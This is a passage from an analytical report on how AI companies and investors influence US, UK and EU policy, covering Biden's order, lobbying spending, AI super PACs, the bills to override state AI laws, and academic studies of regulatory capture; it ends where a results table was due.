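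Statutes held up best through changes of government, but the American ones have not faced the same test. California passed SB 53 after Trump took office, and no governor hostile to it has come to power since. The law has survived pressure from a hostile federal government, though some of that pressure was delayed. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department missed its deadline to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. A possible federal reporting standard that would override state laws had to wait for that list.

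The EU is a better test of a statute's durability. Lawmakers approved the AI Act just before voters elected a more right-wing Parliament in June 2024, and the Act's duties on frontier models still took effect a year later.

The testing agreements don't fit the usual ranking, in which a voluntary commitment is the weakest form. Legal form seems to matter most when a new government wants to get rid of a measure, and even an informal agreement can last if the government doesn't want to end it.

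### The election and the donors

Trump told a rally in Iowa in December 2023 that he would cancel the order Biden had signed about five weeks earlier. Baker McKenzie's *AI tug-of-war* notes that the Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024 and called the order "dangerous". In its place, the party offered AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing", as quoted in the National Law Review.

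Most of the well-known technology investors backed Trump after he had taken this position. David Sacks, the future AI czar, hosted a fundraiser for him in San Francisco in June 2024. Musk and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz endorsed him in mid-July, within days of the platform's adoption. Given these dates, these men probably did not give Trump the idea, though they may have made it more prominent. It is at least as likely that they backed him partly because he already held a position they liked. Musk, the campaign's largest donor, is also a poor example of money being used to oppose regulation, because he publicly supported SB 1047 that August.

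According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the administration justified the repeal by saying that the order burdened American companies and that it reflected ideological bias. The first reason is the industry's argument, while the second has more to do with Republican voters than with AI developers. The charge of bias hardly applies to compute reporting, since a count of arithmetic operations is not obviously political. An administration moved mainly by ideology could have dropped the order's equity provisions and kept the reporting requirement.

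After the revocation, officials kept the testing program and let the reporting program end. Investors were by then well placed to influence that choice. Sacks was advising the president on AI, and Sriram Krishnan had come to the White House from Andreessen Horowitz. The choice is better evidence of industry influence than the revocation itself, because people with close ties to the industry were deciding about one specific duty, but it is still well short of proof. Nobody has produced a company's request to end the reports, and the trade associations' public letters had asked only for lighter ones. Sacks and Krishnan may have believed that the reports were useless.

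The National Law Review also notes that the heads of Amazon, Meta, Google and Tesla attended the inauguration. Their attendance is weak evidence that industry influenced Trump's decision to cancel the order, because he had promised to do so more than a year before.

If Kamala Harris had won, the order would almost certainly have stayed in force and BIS would probably have finished its rule in some form. The election result was therefore close to necessary for what happened. Technology money could have been the deeper cause only if it decided the election. Nobody can show that it did, and the result depended mostly on prices and immigration.

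### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Some opponents of compute reporting objected on legal grounds. Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data* describes the Defense Production Act's power to conduct industry studies, which Biden had used to require regular reports from companies that were mostly building commercial products. Some Republicans in Congress called this a misuse of the act, according to ARI. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that industry also saw it as overreach, although none of the three trade associations that wrote to BIS in 2024 had said so.

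The critics' best argument is that the reporting duty did not fit the purpose of the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to make sure that the military could get steel, aircraft and other goods. The duty was at least partly about whether private products were safe, and unlike a normal industry study, it had no end date. The Supreme Court had also ruled in June 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, which would have made the government's case harder to win.

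Defenders could point to the act's definition of national defense, which includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. A model that could help someone attack a power grid plausibly falls within it. BIS had also been sending mandatory surveys to other industries for decades. Under the order, companies only had to provide information, which is a much smaller imposition than being told what to build.

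No court ever decided the question. The defenders probably had the stronger argument for a single survey, but their case for a permanent system was weaker. Congress had also last renewed the power only until September 2025. Even a President Harris would have needed an extension from Congress within months of taking office, and the Republicans who disliked this use of the act could have demanded changes in return.

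Legal doubts made the reporting duty fragile, but they do not explain its repeal well. Revoking Biden's order left the act in force, so Trump's Commerce Department could have sent a narrower survey or asked Congress for a clearer law. As of July 2026, Trump had not used the act to get information from AI companies. An administration that objected mainly to applying old statutes too broadly also probably would not have sent Anthropic the June letter.

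That episode gives some idea of what the government lost. Biden's order had required companies to share safety test results, including whether users could trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. According to Axios, Amazon raised this kind of weakness before the controls on Anthropic, and officials and companies had no agreed way to judge how serious it was. One person familiar with the events thought a common scale might have prevented the controls. Reports alone would not have supplied that scale, but officials who had been reading them since 2024 could have compared Anthropic's model with others.

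### Britain's promised bill

In Britain, by contrast, the election of July 2024 brought Labour to power after it had promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech two weeks later, which set out its program, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and named no bill. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year and make companies' voluntary testing commitments binding.

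Ministers planned a short bill requiring developers to hand over their models to the government's AI institute for testing. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that they had delayed it because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year. Kyle now wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which the government was disputing with musicians, authors and the House of Lords. Almost a year after the election, the companies had no new duties, and Britain's institute was still testing models by agreement, much as its American counterpart did.

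Copyright is a real reason for delay, but it doesn't explain the first postponement well, since a short bill about testing did not need to mention it. The fear of losing investment is closer to industry influence. It can delay a bill without any lobbying, because a minister who wants data centers will think about how companies might react before any of them get in touch. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is not capture unless companies set out to create the fear. OpenAI's brief threat in 2023 to leave the EU shows that a company can create such fear deliberately, but nothing comparable has come to light about the British bill.

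In 2025, Britain and the United States both had voluntary testing and no national duty to report training runs, although Britain had elected a party that promised more regulation and the United States one that promised less. This is weak evidence that elections matter less than the companies, which are the same in both countries, because the two cases are not independent. Trump's victory was one of the reported reasons for the British delay, so a single American election affected both outcomes. The cases do show that a new government can stop a policy in a day but may need years to start one, and that a manifesto promise and a large parliamentary majority aren't enough to produce binding rules.

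Comparing two countries can't show how Labour would have acted with a friendlier government in Washington. The EU gives a hint, because it faced heavier American pressure than Britain and kept its duties on frontier models. But the EU had finished legislating before Trump won, so European officials who wanted to please his administration would have had to repeal a law, while British ministers only had to hold off on passing one.

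## Money and votes: election spending and the fight over state laws

Nobody can show that technology money decided the 2024 election. AI investors and executives set up their own super PACs for the 2026 congressional elections. Federal law requires super PACs and companies that lobby to disclose what they spend, so money is the best documented form of influence on AI policy. Researchers can compare that spending with results in the fight over whether Congress should override state AI laws, because it has produced a recorded vote and several published drafts.

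### What companies spend on lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. That was 61 percent more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company, as Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

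The table compares each company's lobbying spending in the second quarter of 2026 with the third quarter of 2025. Most of the 2025 figures come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The 2026 figures for the four largest companies come from *OpenAI, Anthropic surge to record lobbying spending ahead of midterms*, and the other 2026 figures come from *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

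| Company | Third quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million | $5.99 million |
| Amazon | $4.4 million | $4.36 million |
| Google | $3.6 million | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $2 million | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | $1.01 million | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.9 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | Under $1 million | $1.2 million |

POGO's total is hard to reconcile with these figures. POGO found a 23 percent rise from the second quarter to the third, which implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' figures in the table add up to $4.42 million. POGO may have added fees that outside lobbying firms reported separately. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains that a company's own figure is supposed to include what it paid those firms, so adding the two counts some money twice. LegiList puts all federal lobbying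 in 2025 at $5.33 billion, while adding the two kinds of report would give $6.16 billion.

AI developers are spending much more on lobbying than they used to. Anthropic reported $360,000 for the first quarter of 2025, according to LegiList, and its spending rose more than fivefold in five quarters. Its 2025 total of $3.13 million was still only about 0.06 percent of all federal lobbying spending. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz spent $660,000 lobbying on AI, digital assets and other issues in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government.

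Counts of AI lobbyists can overstate how many work for the industry. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) found that more than 3,500 federal lobbyists, a quarter of the total, worked on AI issues in 2025. But it counted anyone whose disclosures mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centers, which would include people lobbying against AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which opposes weaker copyright protection, paid lobbyists more than $1 million that year, according to Bloomberg Government. A narrower count by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, found that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, about three for every five members of Congress.

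### What a lobbying report leaves out

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter names seven lobbyists, who contacted both houses of Congress, the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. It also lists the subjects they lobbied on, including export controls, the AI Diffusion Rule and more than a dozen bills. One entry concerns the renewal of the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's compute reporting requirement. But filers don't have to state a position, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic wanted Congress to renew the act, narrow it or let it lapse.

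The report doesn't mention preemption or the draft bill to override state laws that two members of Congress released in the same quarter. Anthropic's lobbyists may well have discussed both under the broad heading "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards".

Companies also don't have to divide their spending by subject. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta lobbied on privacy, encryption and children's online safety as well as AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Nobody outside the company knows how much of its money went toward AI rules. Federal reports exclude state lobbying, so they omit the New York contracts aimed at the RAISE Act.

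OpenAI wrote to the Trump administration in support of overriding state AI laws, according to the Revolving Door Project. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Much of it is, but Anthropic has put tens of millions of dollars behind a group that wants stricter rules.

### Two networks with opposite aims

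Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. By April 2026 it had more than $51 million on hand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026).

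Its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as raising a very large sum, then using it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules and to help possible allies in both parties.

Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, launched a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Much of its backing comes from Anthropic. The company has given $40 million to an affiliate, Public First Action, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026), and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million. Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the company's money on elections. Such a condition has limited effect, because a group that receives $20 million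 for its other work can spend more of its remaining donations on candidates.

Some members of Congress told Earle that Anthropic was using safety as a pretext for holding back competitors. Critics often say that regulation protects incumbents, and Anthropic does have a commercial interest in which rules pass. But its main competitors, OpenAI, Google and Meta, can afford to comply at least as easily. The accusation would be more convincing if Anthropic were spending money to support rules that applied to start-ups.

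Andreessen Horowitz has given more than $115.5 million to political committees this election cycle, according to a New York Times analysis cited in Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*. That total covers all of the firm's interests, not only AI policy.

### The Bores race

Sledge calculates that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of it, or 42 percent, supporting or opposing Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores lost the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in June, finishing second to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher.

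Other counts of spending on the race differ. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him, for a total of about $23 million. Earle puts the support from groups affiliated with Anthropic at $10 million, including $3 million that Public First Action gave to another committee. Such a transfer is easy to count twice or to miss. The counts probably also differ in which committees they assign to each network.

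By all of these counts, however, Bores had more AI money behind him than against him, so the race is poor evidence that AI money can defeat a candidate. Attack ads may be more effective than supportive ones, and Bores might have won without them, but nobody has shown this. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters weren't choosing between a supporter and an opponent of AI rules. Leading the Future saw a prominent supporter of AI rules lose, but it didn't gain an obvious ally.

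### The November results

The networks mostly stayed out of close races in the fall. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, most of it on safe seats. Its most expensive competitive race was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million backing the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

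Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. Because candidates on both sides of the AI dispute lost, a bad year for Republicans is a likelier cause than anything the networks said about AI. Voters were clearer about data centers, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future's fund started at around $100 million and ended the cycle at just over $20 million. Before the vote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

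A super PAC can achieve a high win rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. White's *Election results*, which tracks crypto and AI money together, covers super PAC spending in the primaries for 88 seats. The super PACs got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91 percent, but only 72 percent of the dollars were spent on the winning side. The gap suggests that the committees lost more often where they spent heavily. In an extreme case, a committee that spent $100,000 on each of nine certain winners and $8 million on one loser would have a 90 percent win rate, even though about 90 percent of its money went to the loser.

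### The attempt to override state laws

Leading the Future's main goal is preemption of state AI laws. This is also a priority for CCIA, one of the trade associations that asked BIS in 2024 for less frequent reports. CCIA's chief economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. If the extra revenue were a tenth as large, the saving would fall to about $95 billion.

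The industry's first major attempt to block state AI laws failed on July 1, 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. The margin probably overstates the opposition, because senators who had wanted the moratorium had little to gain from voting for it once it was certain to lose. The proposal was also extreme, since it would have stopped states from acting for a decade with no federal rules to replace theirs. Still, large technology companies failed to get the moratorium despite already spending millions of dollars a quarter on lobbying.

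The vote isn't evidence of how much influence super PACs have, however, because Leading the Future didn't launch until the following month. Its founders may have seen the defeat as a reason to try a different kind of pressure.

Trump then tried to do some of the same thing without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also barred states with "onerous" laws from receiving federal broadband program money not needed for building networks. An executive order cannot itself override a state law, so the task force has to convince a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. The state can keep enforcing the law in the meantime unless a court intervenes.

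It is easier to connect the order with the industry than to connect the moratorium's defeat with its critics. OpenAI had sent the administration a letter asking it to support preemption, and technology lobbyists were finding the states hard to manage. Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts* quotes one of them, Greta Joynes of the firm Brownstein, describing clients as "playing Whac-a-Mole at the state level." But Trump himself disliked regulation, and the fact that his order followed OpenAI's letter doesn't show that he needed persuading.

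On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A month later, Axios' *AI+ Government* still called the removal of state AI laws "a distant goal".

### From the Great American AI Act to a federal floor

Later proposals offered supporters of state laws more in return. On June 4, 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI.

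In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so a company that stayed out of compliance could have faced a much higher federal penalty. Trahan's office said that the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. But as Roll Call points out, the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. California would also have lost its requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data.

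Opponents had a good argument even though the draft was stricter than the moratorium. A state legislature can respond quickly to a new danger, while Congress may take years to update a national standard. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group ARI, said the draft would turn a floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. Like the industry, ARI was spending money to influence the bill, running advertisements in Massachusetts that urged Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

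Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part separately on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, which would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, lists duties that vary with the developer's size, including model cards (published descriptions of a model), independent audits and incident reports. It does not list advance notice of training runs. The bill would use compute to decide which companies to regulate, as the state laws do, but would not restore the compute reporting that ended in January 2025.

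The preemption clause, Section 9(b), would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas of risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The word "new" could be read as sparing laws already in force, but the sponsors promised a uniform national standard, and the existing state laws differ from one another.

The clause might also have left a gap below the compute threshold. As Broadband Breakfast describes it, the clause protected AI developers in general, although the bill's duties applied only above 10^26 operations. If so, a company that trained an equally capable model more efficiently, with 8 × 10^25 operations, would have had no federal duties, and states could not have imposed new ones in those areas.

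On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised version with floor preemption, under which state laws more protective than the federal one survive. If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could still require a report within 72 hours, which a uniform standard would prevent, and another state could later require one within 24 hours. A state law covering the developer at 8 × 10^25 operations would presumably survive too, since it would be more protective than no law.

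A floor gives companies much less of what they wanted. They would still have to keep up with each state's rules, so CCIA's complaint about a patchwork would remain. The patchwork is a smaller problem for some duties than for others. A developer that reports every incident within 24 hours meets every state's deadline, but it can't use one audit everywhere if states demand different tests.

| Proposal | State laws it would block | Result |
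|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | AI laws in general, for ten years | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Sponsors introduced the frontier part as a separate bill |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act as revised, November 2026 | Laws less protective than the federal one | Trahan had released only a summary by November 29 |

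Safety groups' campaign against preemption, under way since June, could explain the November change. So could the election two weeks earlier, which gave Democrats a House majority from January and left Trahan with less reason to compromise. Neither explanation fits well with the idea that the industry's election spending had made Congress more favorable to it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action on the bill after its referral to committee in July. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

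### Losses in the states

CCIA also lost in Connecticut. It opposed SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a committee hearing in March 2026, and in May it asked Governor Ned Lamont for a veto, arguing that the bill "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont signed the bill. The defeat was minor and is weaker evidence about the power of money than the 99-to-1 vote, because a trade association's letter costs very little and governors often ignore such letters.

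OpenAI has responded to the deadlock in Washington by lobbying states to pass similar laws. It aims to persuade enough of them to create a national standard, a strategy its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, calls "reverse federalism". Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* describes the goal as state safety laws "that the industry can live with". Some of these laws are fairly demanding. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, often a critic of OpenAI, was pleasantly surprised that the company endorsed mandatory audits in Illinois.

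This makes the defeats harder to interpret. A company that loses on preemption may still get most of what it wants if states copy a law it helped to shape, as New York copied much of California's. Votes on preemption show whether companies could block state laws altogether, but not how much they influenced what those laws require.

### Does money work by deterrence?

People who think the money is effective can reply that it influences legislators before a bill reaches a vote. A legislator who has watched Leading the Future spend $8 million against Bores may decide not to introduce an AI bill, or may write a weaker one. Voting records wouldn't show either effect, so judging the spending by the industry's defeats would miss its largest effects.

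This argument is serious because the Fairshake model is meant to work by deterrence. Deterrence also explains why a super PAC might want to leave money unspent. Leading the Future's original $100 million could have paid for about twelve campaigns as large as the one against Bores. Twelve members are less than 3 percent of the House, but few members sponsor AI safety bills, and those who do might reasonably expect to be targeted.

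But if the theory is testable, a strong threat should have led to fewer and weaker proposals after August 2025, especially after Bores lost in June 2026. The opposite seems to have happened. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's audit requirement in July, Trahan moved toward stronger state powers in November, and by December three bills in Congress would have let a regulator block dangerous models. POGO also cites a count of at least 99 federal AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harms.

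(CCIA's count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, is less useful here. It covers every kind of AI bill, and Leading the Future did not exist for the first seven months of that year.)

Public First has probably weakened the threat as well. A sponsor who expects $8 million in attacks may now also expect $10 million or more in support. Deterrence works best when one side has all the money. Crypto companies came close to that in 2024, but the AI industry is funding both sides.

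Some cases do fit the deterrence argument. In one, an anonymous source claimed that a super PAC's attacks on Bores had frightened Governor Kathy Hochul when she rewrote the RAISE Act in December 2025. That was six months before the primary, so the attacks may have affected the law whether or not they affected voters. The evidence is this one account of her state of mind, and she had other reasons to copy California. The account is still the most direct testimony that AI election money changed a frontier AI rule.

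The GAIN AI Act would have made chip makers offer their most advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Its supporters wanted it in the annual defense bill, but lawmakers left it out in late 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called this a "massive lobbying win". Because lawmakers can leave a provision out of a large bill without a separate vote, a company can win without a public defeat for the other side. Nvidia had spent only $1.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, so access and arguments may have mattered more than the amount it spent.

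That success may not last. "Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls" (The Washington Sun, December 2026) reported that Congress was considering tighter controls in this year's defense bill. The proposal had also been public from the start, and lawmakers made it despite Nvidia's opposition, so this was ordinary lobbying against a known bill rather than deterring lawmakers from proposing one.

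A frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, died in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House sent a letter calling it "unfixable". Fiefia then ousted a sitting state senator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter may have discouraged Republican legislators in other states from introducing their own bills, or Fiefia's win may have encouraged them.

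Deterrence could also weaken a bill before its sponsor introduces it. Sponsors now routinely exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from the heaviest duties, which might reflect fear of investors' election spending or a sensible wish to spare start-ups. Early private drafts would be the best evidence. Bores shared his with AI companies, and other sponsors have probably done the same. If sponsors' first drafts became weaker after August 2025 while their stated views stayed the same, that would be much stronger evidence of deterrence than any election result.

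## What academic studies of influence found

Academic researchers rarely see a sponsor's private drafts or a company's letters to officials, so their studies of influence on AI policy mostly rely on interviews, news reports and public comments. The interviews and news reports suggest that companies influence policy in many ways, but researchers found no sign in the comments that companies supply more evidence than other groups. These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the researchers measured different things. None of the main AI studies tested whether a company's request changed a rule.

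### Interviews with policy experts

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is based on 17 expert interviews, one of them with a group, about how AI companies were trying to influence US policy. The researchers held the interviews in January and February 2024, and found the experts through lists of AI policy specialists, the staff of relevant institutions, web searches and referrals. Two interviews were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with people at European and British think tanks. The researchers looked for a range of political views, but did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models.

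Wei showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence, then asked which mattered most in AI policy and whether any were missing. This made the answers easy to compare but probably raised the counts, because people recognize more items on a list than they think of unprompted. A count of 15 means experts in 15 interviews considered a channel important. It doesn't measure how often companies use the channel or how well it works.

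Interviewees mentioned agenda-setting most often, in 15 interviews. It means influencing which questions policymakers ask before anyone drafts a rule, for example by describing AI as a race with China that regulation would make the US lose. Companies also publish voluntary safety policies that can become the starting point for a law, as happened with SB 53. A former congressional staffer said companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared this to debating strategy with the military using statistics that only the military can produce.

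In 13 interviews, experts named advocacy, which covers ordinary lobbying through private meetings, dinners and briefings. One researcher said elected officials "kind of have to meet with" lobbyists, because refusing looks like a snub. The same researcher thought the strongest influence came from the appearance of an industry consensus. Trade associations help create that appearance, and two European interviewees suggested that the largest companies have the most control over the associations' decisions. If so, the similar letters that the three associations sent to BIS in 2024 may reflect the views of fewer companies than the associations' membership lists suggest.

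Academic capture, which came up in ten interviews, is influence over officials by way of researchers. Companies fund university laboratories and supply computing power that universities can't afford, which encourages academics to study what is useful to companies. This doesn't require anyone to change their mind, since a company can fund people who already agree with it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that a 2024 article calling for AI policy based on science and evidence did not disclose the for-profit industry affiliations of five of its seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta. That is a failure of disclosure, but it doesn't show that the affiliations changed the article's argument or that the argument is wrong.

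Nine interviews covered information management, in which companies control what officials can find out. Companies do this mostly by withholding information. One expert pointed out that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Companies can also share only their most flattering examples of responsible use.

Participants in seven interviews described influence through status, in which officials defer to people with technical or social prestige. Executives who oppose regulation sometimes dismiss outside experts as "old" and say the engineers who build AI aren't afraid of it. One European interviewee thought politicians simply like to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Media capture also came up in seven interviews. Companies pay for sponsored articles and host events with news outlets, though both interviewees with experience in Congress added that the press can be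 very hostile to technology companies.

Even so, most of the interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. In early 2024, they mostly feared that companies' influence would lead to weak rules or none, and they worried less that large companies would use regulation to shut out small ones. Only three interviews discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one economist said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

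The rankings are already somewhat out of date. Donations and gifts came up as an important channel in only four interviews, but Leading the Future launched its super PAC eighteen months later, and money would probably rank higher in new interviews.

The expert interviews are also not fully independent of other evidence. One think tank executive cited Corporate Europe Observatory's figure for the share of the European Commission's AI meetings held with industry, so the interviews and the European meeting records are partly the same evidence.

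The experts also disagreed about what regulation is for. They named 14 goals, and preventing harm was the only one that came up in most interviews. Calling something capture requires a view of what the public interest is, so two experts could reasonably disagree about whether a company's exemption was capture.

### Counting capture in news stories

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to quantify industry influence by coding news articles. They listed 27 patterns of capture in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They found 249 instances in 100 articles.

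The articles came from two sources. The researchers drew 25 at random from a collection that they had built up by sharing stories with one another. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around four events: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. (The team's own summary describes all 100 articles as coming from around these events, but the team selected only the Reuters stories that way.)

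The researchers began with 24,629 search results and kept the Reuters stories whose headlines contained at least one of 17 terms. Ten of the terms were "Musk", "CEO" and company names, and the others included "regulat", "policy" and "summit". None referred to a union, a university or a campaign group, so the filter would have excluded a story headlined "Consumer groups win changes to AI bill". The researchers then chose 181 relevant stories by hand and sampled 75 of them.

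Two members of the team read each article separately and marked the patterns they saw. They marked exactly the same patterns in 21 articles, some of the same patterns in 44, and none of the same patterns in 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. For example, one of them had marked a partnership between Mistral and a German defense start-up as economic coercion of the government, but the team decided that coercion required an explicit threat and removed the label.

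Discussion like this is a normal way to correct mistakes, and some disagreements arose only because one coder had missed a passage. But the coders agreed so little at the start that the total of 249 depends heavily on their shared judgment. Another team with the same 100 articles and the same list might have found 150 or 350.

The choice of articles mattered even more. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the stories that the researchers had shared with one another, but in only 3 percent of the Reuters stories. The revolving door, in which people move between government and industry, appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent, respectively. One would expect these gaps if people who study capture mostly share stories about capture. The gaps also mean that neither lobbying figure is a good estimate of how common lobbying is, even in the news.

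Apart from attempts to influence the public debate, the most common patterns involved evading the law. The coders recorded companies disregarding existing laws in what appears to be 17 percent of the articles, and interpreting them in a strained or self-serving way in 14 percent. The laws covered competition, privacy, copyright and labor. These violations may be serious, but a company that breaks a privacy law has not captured it. If anything, the violation suggests that the law requires something the company doesn't want to do. It would be evidence of capture if industry pressure explained why nobody enforced the law, but a news story about the violation usually can't establish that. These cases also provide little evidence about compute reporting or safety frameworks.

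Almost half of the articles contained an argument that the team saw as justifying capture. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 percent of articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15 percent. Competitiveness appeared in 12 percent. The team also counted it as a pattern of capture when a government adopted the industry's framing of an issue, and eight articles combined this with an appeal to competitiveness. However, a coder reading an article can tell only that a minister uses the same framing as the industry, not whether the minister got it from the industry.

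A sample of news stories also can't show how often companies succeed, because that requires counting their failures. The coders could mark an article as containing no capture, and did so for 11 of the Reuters stories, but the list of patterns had no entry for a company that asked for something and lost. The sample misses successes that drew little coverage, too. In the last weeks before SB 53 passed, for example, California narrowed the duty to report stolen model weights. That may have been the kind of change a company would ask for, but it was too small and technical to make much news.

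The rise over time is also hard to interpret. The Reuters stories contained about two patterns each around the British and South Korean summits, and about three around the French summit in early 2025. Companies may have become more influential, but Trump had also just returned to office, and Reuters may have changed what it covered.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They call the work descriptive and say it doesn't measure the extent of capture or its causes. They nonetheless conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's power as an emergency. The 249 instances don't justify that conclusion, though other evidence might. Their list of patterns is more useful than the count, because it gives investigators a fairly complete set of things to look for.

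### Evidence in comments on federal AI policy

In public comments, companies, universities and campaign groups all answer the same questions from the same agency, so their answers can be compared in a way that Wei's interviews and Birhane's news stories don't allow. Tran and colleagues collected comments from 40 federal AI dockets (a docket is the public file on a proposed rule or a request for information). They used only dockets where the agency had later responded in some form, which probably excludes the BIS reporting proposal. The dockets held 13,698 comments. Removing comments shorter than two pages, copies from mass campaigns and files they couldn't read left 2,664, including 709 from businesses.

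The team used a language model to find every source that a comment cited, then used a regression to compare the groups. Regression is needed because long comments naturally cite more. The version they used, negative binomial regression, suits counts that vary widely from one case to the next. It also allowed for the fact that some organizations cite heavily in everything they write and that some dockets attract more citations than others. The result amounts to a formula:

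expected citations ≈ 4 × group multiplier × (length ÷ typical length)^1.26

A business comment of typical length is expected to contain 4 citations, so the multiplier for businesses is 1. The table gives the multipliers for the other groups and separate comparisons for research articles and legal sources.

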